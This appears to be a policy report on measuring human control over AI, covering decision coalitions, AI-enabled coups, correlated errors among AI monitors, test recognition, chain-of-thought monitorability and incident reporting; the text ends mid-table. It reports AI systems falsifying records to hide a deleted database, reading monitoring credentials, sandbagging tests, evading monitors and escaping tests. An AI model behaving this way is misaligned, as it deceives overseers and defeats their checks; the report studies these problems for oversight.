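The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted. Any five members form a majority, so there are 126 possible minimal coalitions. Federal Reserve staff draft several policy options before each interest-rate meeting, and if AI wrote those drafts, it would have some control over the agenda. The Federal Reserve releases the drafts only after about five years, which is too late for a warning.

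The US Supreme Court is an example of how decisions can be shaped before a vote. Four of its nine justices can choose to hear a case, but the court receives several thousand petitions a year and hears about 60. Most of the justices rely on shared memos, each written by one law clerk to summarise a petition, and the court refuses any petition that no justice lists for discussion. Looking only at coalitions of justices would miss the clerks' influence, and would also miss the influence of an AI that drafted their memos.

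A few people's choices at an AI company can affect very large numbers of users. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective decisions arise throughout the development of machine-learning systems. It models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one choice. For a chatbot, this means asking who selected the training data, who wrote the rules on its behaviour, and who approved its release.

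Coalitions in different bodies may also overlap through a shared model. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* predicts that American governments will use AI more than they do today to adjudicate disputes, enforce the law and conduct military operations. If a court, a police force and an army all relied on one model to prepare their options, that model would influence every decision they made, even if only humans voted in each body. This would be a step towards a single coalition that settles all choices, and examining each body separately would not reveal it.

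Many of the records in the table are secret for good reasons, such as protecting judges' deliberations or military plans, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know who decides. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* warns that without federal safeguards, AI will make power illegible to the public. An inspector with access to the records could publish only summary statistics, such as the share of appeals that the software ranked too low for any judge to read.

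### Formal votes and real influence

Vote totals can misrepresent who has influence, and the coalition metrics correct some of this. In the 1960s, six supervisors governed Nassau County, in New York State, with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. Passing a measure took 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest holders could pass one, and no measure could pass without at least two of them. The supervisor with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could therefore never change a result. The lawyer John Banzhaf used examples like this to argue for measuring how often a voter's choice is decisive. pᵢ also shows this lack of influence, since it is zero for three of the six supervisors.

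The metrics are less reliable when influence comes from outside the formal rules. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, a decisive coalition under the company's rules, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had no votes, but the board could not run the company without them. An investigator who read only the rules would have named the wrong coalition. The same investigator would also miss the change if AI later took over so much of the work that a similar threat would no longer work.

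### Advice as a kind of membership

An AI that only advises can have as much influence as one with a vote. Suppose five people decide yes-or-no questions by majority, and each independently follows the AI's advice 80% of the time. The committee will adopt the AI's recommendation in about 94% of cases. But the members might have reached the same conclusions without it, especially if the advice is good, so the rate of agreement doesn't measure the AI's influence.

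A committee could measure an AI's influence by having members record a provisional vote before they see its advice and a final vote after. If the advice changed the majority in two cases out of 100, the AI would be little more than a consultant, but if it did so in 40, it would be reasonable to treat the AI as a member. Boudreaux follows a similar practice, setting out his own ideas before asking a model anything. The method fails if the AI also prepared the evidence behind the provisional votes.

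Concentration is a greater concern when people face more decisions than they can study. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of items, which voters could handle with AI's help. This might give citizens more detailed control over policy. But if millions of voters followed one model on items they hadn't read, the model's maker could settle close results, even though a list of the smallest groups able to decide the vote would still contain only human voters.

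### Whether anyone can observe agenda control

Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about options that the AI has excluded. This is too pessimistic when the AI selects from an existing list. A court has a record of every appeal, and a company can keep every job application. An inspector could take a random sample of the excluded cases, have people judge them, and count how many should have gone further. The inspector could also plant strong cases and see whether the AI selects them.

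Boudreaux's description fits better when the AI writes the options, since nobody has a list of the ideas it left out. A second team could develop options without AI, and comparing the two sets would show what the AI had missed. This is expensive, so a central bank might do it for one meeting a year. The team may also have absorbed the AI's assumptions from earlier papers or the news.

Hidden influence can also change what people want, a form of power that the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished from power over decisions and power over agendas. An AI that gradually changed committee members' preferences would leave the votes, the coalitions and the list of options intact. The provisional votes would not reveal this influence, because the members would already have changed their minds.

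### Authority held by a few people

People in general could lose most of their influence while someone remained fully in control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a powerful head of state could push for military AI systems that put his commands first, despite legal limits. Others might build an AI that is secretly loyal to one actor while appearing to serve the law and the public. After a coup, AI workers could replace strikers and even the coup's own supporters, which would give the new rulers an unusually stable hold on power.

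Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service, tried to seize power. Elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An organisation chart would not have shown that the outcome depended on those soldiers. If obedient machines had been in their place, the committee might have succeeded without anyone else's cooperation.

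RAND's composition metric would not detect this kind of concentration. In a dictatorship with one human ruler and a million AI officials, only the ruler could switch off the AI, yet the coalition would be 100% human. The size metric would detect this concentration only if investigators counted the people who carry out orders as well as those who give them.

Existing measures capture parts of this concentration.

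- **Winning coalitions.** The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), score countries from 0 to 1 by the size of the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office. They base the score on political institutions, such as how a country chooses its leaders, so it would not move if loyal AI replaced the army.
- **Voting power.** Company filings show who could settle a shareholder vote alone. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which develops AI models, because some of its shares carry ten votes each.
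- **Wealth.** According to the World Inequality Database, the richest 1% hold about 36% of global wealth, and this share has been broadly stable since around 1980. The richest 0.001% have kept gaining, and now own about three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. A measure of concentration therefore has to look at very small groups.

None of these was designed for AI, and no established measure of authority held through AI appears to exist. A direct measure would count the people who could refuse an order. For an important order, such as using force against a crowd, investigators could ask how many people would have to cooperate and how many refusals would stop it. If a police operation needed 500 officers last year and needs 50 with drones this year, the number of people who could refuse has fallen by 90%, even though the chain of command looks the same.

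AI companies could count how many people can change a model's instructions or training without another person's approval, and how many can use its most capable version. The second number matters because exclusive access can concentrate power even without a coup. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that the shift from AI as a tool to AI as an autonomous actor directly affects people's ability to pursue the goals they value. If a few hundred people directed the most capable agents while everyone else used much weaker ones, most people would find it harder to compete with those few or hold them to account.

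### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. These would apply in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military uses and critical infrastructure, and would reflect what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the composition of coalitions when it assesses AI risk.

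The wording of such a rule would matter a great deal. In a committee of n members that needs q votes, with a AI members,

every coalition includes a human if a < q

humans can decide alone if n − a ≥ q

In the committee of five, at most two members can be AIs, whether the rule requires a human in every winning coalition or requires that humans can decide alone. In a committee of nine that needs six votes, the first rule allows five AI members and the second only three. With five AI members, the four humans could block any decision but could not pass one, including a decision to remove the AI members. Regaining control requires humans to be able to act as well as veto, so policymakers would do better to adopt the second rule.

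A company could easily satisfy even that rule on paper by filling the human seats with people who owe their jobs to one executive, or who vote as the AI recommends. Regulators would have to check that these people are independent of each other as well as of the AI, for instance by looking at who can dismiss them and how often their final votes differ from the AI's advice.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations and governments to track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change looks catastrophic. In the interview, Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many. RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. RAND has not yet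 shown that the metrics work on a real institution. A central bank that already publishes its votes would be an easy place to test them.

Finally, they propose that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of agency accelerated. That would depend on keeping human experts, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation. A committee could test itself once a year by preparing and holding a meeting without AI, from the first draft of the options to the final vote. If the members could not produce options by the deadline, they would know that AI had become indispensable to their decisions, regardless of who was allowed to vote.

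## When monitoring and statistics depend on AI

Most indicators of human control over AI depend partly on AI, because AI systems now do some of the work of collecting, categorizing and interpreting the data. A central bank committee that met without AI once a year, for example, could still rely on AI for the inflation figures it discussed. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people can only control what they can see, and that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

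A fault in a widely used AI system, or deception by it, could weaken people's control and spoil the evidence of that weakening at the same time. Readings might then stay reassuring when they should cause alarm. Most measuring faults don't carry this risk because they are unrelated to the thing being measured.

### Honest error, shared error and falsification

Suppose the electricity company has an AI system read its control-room logs and report what share of the balancing system's actions broke the rules. Honest errors are ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an abbreviation. If the reader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, then

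reported share = 0.90 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

If the true share rose from 1% to 5%, the measured share would rise from 5.9% to 9.3%. The company would see an increase of about 60% when violations had become five times as common.

Shared errors are mistakes that several systems make on the same cases. Suppose the company adds an AI system from another supplier as a check, and each system misses 10% of violations. If their misses are unrelated, both systems miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of violations. But if 8% of violations look harmless to both, perhaps because they learned from similar examples, both miss just over 8%. Out of 1,000 violations, that is about 80 missed instead of ten, and adding another system with the same blind spot would hardly reduce the number. Engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail together because they rely on the same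 thing. It could also make all the shutdown steps fail at once.

Falsification means altering data on purpose. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, replayed recordings of normal sensor readings to the control system while it did the damage. The coding assistant that hid a deleted database behind fake user records did something similar on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Adding more monitors doesn't help against falsification if they all read the same altered log.

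### How often AI judges fail together

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models that act as judges. These judges decide which of two answers is better, a job that resembles monitoring. The researchers summarised a group of n judges by the number of independent judges it is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Ten judges built from five freely downloadable models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected by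 chance.

At that correlation, if two monitors each missed 10% of violations, about 6% of violations would get past both, so the 8% in the electricity example is plausible. The result might differ for monitoring, since picking the better answer is a different task from spotting a violation.

Changing supplier seems to reduce correlated errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer, and also among models that were individually accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the most advanced judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google (0.40). Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised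 decision models were correlated too. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Shared errors can also make a change in an indicator look better established than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems on the same 100 cases, treating their 1,000 votes as independent overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that this method produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that treated each case as one observation did not. Low measured correlation between judges doesn't prove that they are safe to rely on, because a blind spot confined to a few judges can lower the average correlation while making majority decisions less reliable.

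### Incident databases that language models sort

Language models already classify much of the evidence on AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses one to sort every report in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, and TIME magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used the results. Mylius (2025) described the tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Spot checks at the time suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents, and he advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

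MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models' classifications of ten incidents with the answers two experts agreed on after classifying the incidents themselves. Several models matched the experts on severity, cause and broad type of risk. But on the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their wrong answers and propose clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and on every scale it agreed with the experts at least as closely as they agreed with each other. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had prompted them. Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, since a model that matched the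 experts on nine of them could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 55% and almost 100%. MIT plans to test the tracker on more incidents, including some that it doesn't use for revisions.

The experts were also an imperfect standard. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, but this consistency can mislead, because a model with a fixed misunderstanding would also be very consistent.

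Errors in filtering are harder to find than errors in classification. The Loss of Control Observatory's first AI filter discarded about 3.2 million posts. If one in 1,000 of those had described a real incident, the Observatory would have lost about 3,200 relevant posts, over three times the 895 it kept. People could check this by reading a random sample of 3,000 discarded posts, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. If they found no real incidents, that would suggest the rate was below about one in 1,000.

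METR also used an AI agent to compile part of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its list of cases in which agents misbehaved. The agent found 24 of the cases by searching public documents. Readers can check those cases, but not any that the agent missed.

### Machine-coded official statistics

Statistical agencies have used machine learning for years, mostly to turn written answers into standard codes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, surveys employers about workplace injuries. Until 2014, people read every description and assigned codes for the worker's occupation, the type of injury, the event that caused it and so on. Software now assigns a code whenever its confidence passes a set threshold, and people do the rest. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the software's share for each type of code. (SOII is the survey's acronym.)

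| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

The fall in 2020 was deliberate. BLS had people code every case that mentioned covid, because the disease was new and common, and later trained the software on those cases. The fall in 2023 coincided with a new classification of injuries, which required BLS to convert its training data.

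Software that learns from past cases is least reliable on new kinds of case, which are often the early warning. If an AI system injured a worker by overriding a safety limit, software trained on older accidents might classify the case, with high confidence, as ordinary equipment failure. Covid was impossible to overlook, so BLS knew that it needed people to classify the cases, but an agency might not notice the first few dozen injuries of an unfamiliar kind. It could reduce this risk by having people read a small random sample of the cases that the software classifies with high confidence, in addition to the low-confidence ones.

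Agencies also estimate missing answers, a practice called imputation, and a model trained on earlier answers can hide a change. Suppose the share of firms that could operate without AI falls from 80% to 60% in a year. If 70% of firms reply and the model fills in the rest using last year's pattern, the published figure will be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80, or 66%, which misses nearly a third of the fall. The error grows if the firms most dependent on AI are the least likely to reply.

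### Surveys that AI can answer

Some indicators of control come from surveys that ask people how much they depend on AI or whether they feel disempowered. Westwood built an AI agent that can answer such surveys by itself (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). It adopts an invented person's age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. With about 500 words of instructions, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to screen out careless respondents and bots.

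In one check, the survey instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent always typed 17. It also matched its apparent knowledge to the education level of its invented persona, naming 95.5% of state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when posing as someone who had not finished high school. Westwood showed that a user could instruct the agent to push a poll in a chosen direction.

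It is unclear whether many such agents take part in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed an agent completing a survey from a link, but did not show that it could keep an account on a commercial panel and pass its identity checks. Two of the five authors have ties to the survey company Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a Prolific-funded study found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders could not verify this because Prolific had not let them use its detection tool.

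Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also surveyed 211 people in person. Of their 12 detection tests, they kept the five that flagged many AI agents and very few of these people.

| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
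| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Four other platforms | 8.6–14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The rate for Prolific was not significantly higher than that for the people surveyed in person. Online respondents who pasted text or looked up answers could also have failed, so the failures are not an exact count of AI agents. The tests may also miss people who use AI to help write their answers, which seems to be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

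Zhang and colleagues also asked whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed, so the suspect responses made AI use look more acceptable than it was. A survey about dependence on AI could be skewed in the same way. Suppose the share of real workers who say they could do their jobs without AI falls from 60% to 52%, while fake respondents rise from 2% to 20% of the sample and 90% of them say they could. The published figure would fall only from 60.6% to 59.6%.

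One agent, whose designer knew every test in advance, was never detected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while each survey paid only $1. As Zhang and colleagues conclude, fraudsters would lose money on it. A government that wanted to distort a poll could afford the loss, since 1,000 fake responses would cost about $6,200, but it would still need accounts that passed the platform's identity checks. Official surveys are less exposed because statisticians choose the households or firms from a register, so nobody can sign up repeatedly. But a manager who receives an official form can still ask a chatbot to fill it in.

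### Test recognition and written reasoning

AI companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Claude to rate how much work Claude does. Both methods rely on the monitored system behaving as it usually does and on the monitor understanding that behaviour.

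A test can fail when the product being tested recognises it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only during them. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models can develop a similar ability in training without anyone intending it.

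In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment that trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning showed that they often suspected they were being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some models did worse on a test when a high score would have made their deployment less likely.

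Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This has been useful because models often state what they are trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text. Its model card described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

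These findings show what Astra can do when told to hide, not that it hides by choice. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. That may well be right, but the number of flags depends on both the amount of misbehaviour and the share that the monitors catch. If that share had fallen from 80% to 40%, the flags would have halved even if Astra misbehaved as often as its predecessor. Such a large fall is unlikely for open violations, because OpenAI's monitors follow actions as well as reasoning. It is more plausible for misbehaviour that shows up mainly in the reasoning, such as deliberate underperformance.

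Models' written reasoning could become even less useful for monitoring them. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could not follow models' reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Monitoring systems' visible behavior, as the Observatory does, would still work if written reasoning became useless, but it often detects problems only after a system has acted.

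### Estimating how many cases every list missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from every list. Suppose one list contains 100 incidents, another contains 80, and 40 appear on both. The first list contains half of the incidents on the second, so it probably contains about half of all incidents.

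total = (100 × 80) / 40 = 200

The two lists contain 140 different incidents between them, so about 60 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that an incident's appearance on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other. This assumption fails if both lists draw on the same source. Suppose 400 incidents occur and users post only half of them on X. If two projects search X independently and find 100 and 80 of the 200 posted incidents, they will have about 40 in common, and the formula will again give 200. That estimate misses the 200 incidents that were never posted. Two projects that use the same language model as a filter would have the same problem, even if they searched different websites.

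Lists can also overlap too little, as those of the Observatory and the OECD monitor probably would. If lists of 100 and 80 had only five incidents in common, the formula would give a total of 1,600, mostly because the two sources look for different things. A language model that failed to recognise two reports of the same event would also reduce the overlap and inflate the total, while one that merged separate events would do the opposite.

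A better pair would be an AI company's own logs and a list of reports from its customers, both limited to the same type of incident. The company would have to give an outsider access to its logs. Comparing the two sources would show whether the customers' reports covered a smaller share of incidents each year, which would itself be a warning sign.

### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is a random sample that people collect and classify without seeing the AI's answers. Statisticians can use it to estimate the AI's error rates and correct the published figure.

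true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the electricity company, (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives the correct 5%. Checking 1,000 cases at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work. If 5% of those cases were violations, the sample would contain about 50, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about eight percentage points. The equivalent for surveys is to interview a smaller sample in person, as Zhang and colleagues did. If an interview cost $200, a quarterly sample of 1,000 people would cost $800,000 a year.

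Physical meters protect against falsification if the AI can't reach them. After a shutdown order, a grid company's own meter would show whether a data centre was still drawing power, whatever the centre's software reported. A meter is cheap and its readings are hard to dispute, but it can't show what the chips are computing. It has to stay off the network that the AI uses, so someone has to go and read it.

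Paper records work in a similar way if people create them as events happen. Election officials in several American states check machine counts by reading a random sample of paper ballots by eye, and a few hundred ballots can confirm a result when the margin is wide. A hospital could have doctors write down their own diagnosis in one case out of 50 before they see the AI's. Printing an AI-written log would add nothing, because the printout would contain the same errors.

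Using separate suppliers takes more staff time than it seems to. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the most advanced judges shared few errors with the weaker, freely downloadable ones. If an advanced judge that errs in 8% of cases works alongside a weaker one that errs in 34%, the measured correlations imply that both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two advanced judges. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6 or 7% for the advanced pair, and people would have to settle every disagreement.

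Agencies could also publish the share of each statistic that AI produces, as BLS does for its injury codes. This takes almost no extra work, since the software already records whether a person or the AI assigned each code. Readers could use the share to see which figures a systematic fault in the AI would affect most, though not whether the codes are right. A sudden jump in the share would be a reason to check the series by hand.

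### Whether people would see more without AI monitors

Defenders of AI monitoring point out that it covers far more than people could. One person would need about 6,100 hours, more than three years of full-time work, to read the Observatory's 183,420 screened posts at two minutes each. No company could employ enough staff to read every action its agents take. People are also not always better judges. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, let a cybersecurity evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. Removing AI monitors would leave people with less information and slower warnings.

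This is a strong argument for keeping AI monitors, but not for relying on them alone. People can estimate how good a monitor is by checking a random sample of cases. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on the total number of cases, so a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of at most about three percentage points whether there are 100,000 cases or 100 million. The amount of human checking can therefore stay fixed while the AI's workload grows a thousandfold.

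Random samples often miss rare events. If 50 serious violations were hidden among a million actions, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one or more. Finding them requires a system that checks every action, and testing that system requires deliberately planted errors, including some unlike anything in its training data. Inspectors would have to keep writing new errors, because in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the only agent that consistently escaped detection was the one whose designer had seen the tests.

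## Who would collect the measures and what would trigger action

An organisation that plants errors, times drills or checks samples needs access to the records and enough independence to publish a bad result, and few have both. AI companies hold the best data about their own systems, but an alarming result could drive away customers or bring regulation. Statistical offices don't have this conflict of interest, but they see little of what happens inside AI companies.

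### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have usually worked on the companies' terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Evaluators have also tended to start late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work itself, but the dates of the incident support its argument.

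In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR this access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with an AI company should evaluate it.

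OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

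These terms are better than letting a company approve the whole text, but the companies can still end the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The evaluations are also narrow in scope. Evaluators at OpenAI will examine whether models work against their developers and whether monitors would notice, but not whether a hospital could operate without those models.

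### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can require providers of general-purpose AI models to answer its questions. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August.

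Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's code of practice gives signatories two days to make a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies do report incidents, but her officials lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

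The Commission therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has so far only requested information. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who said formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

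Two weaknesses limit these powers. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents began in tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts therefore think the law doesn't apply, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission also depends heavily on companies' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

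### American states and the White House accord

In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October California adopted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

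The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. None of these layers includes a duty to publish. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The accord has therefore produced no measurements yet, and any it does produce may not be made public.

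### Other possible collectors

National AI security institutes have technical skill and no commercial stake, but Britain's AISI relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested. The US government's scheme for examining advanced models before release, which the president ordered in June, is also voluntary.

Statistical offices can sample the whole economy, and some can require answers. The UK's Office for National Statistics can legally compel businesses to reply to many of its surveys, whereas the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey is voluntary. International panels mostly assess evidence that others have collected, but the EU's scientific panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

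| Measure | Who could collect it | Power to compel it today |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | European Commission, US states | Yes, for serious incidents at the largest developers |
| Shutdown drills | Embedded evaluators, security institutes | Almost none; companies have to agree |
| Staff able to run a service without AI | Energy, health and financial regulators | Often, through existing rights to see records |
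| Human labour behind AI | Statistical offices | Partial, where surveys are compulsory |
| Decisions without meaningful review | Sector regulators, public auditors | In some sectors |
| Who holds decision authority | Courts, parliaments and company boards, about themselves | Little for outsiders |

Legal powers over AI companies are strongest for incidents, but regulators would not need those companies' cooperation to count staff or time fallback tests.

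### When an incident should trigger a response

Collecting measures achieves little if nobody has decided which results should trigger action. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control and did not agree on its best warning signs. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside validation, and was harder for open models, which anyone can modify and run. There were also no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The researchers recommended that governments agree on criteria for detection, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures.

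The EU and California have since introduced reporting thresholds, but most apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) counts only if it results in harm. The developer could see the theft but probably not the harm, which would happen on somebody else's computers. By their reading, California requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.

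Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Investigators first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the case is within scope, then check for conditions that require immediate escalation. If there are none, they consider related incidents, the severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

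| Outcome | Main conditions | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of developer control; or severe harm that crosses borders | 5 | State-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code for espionage |
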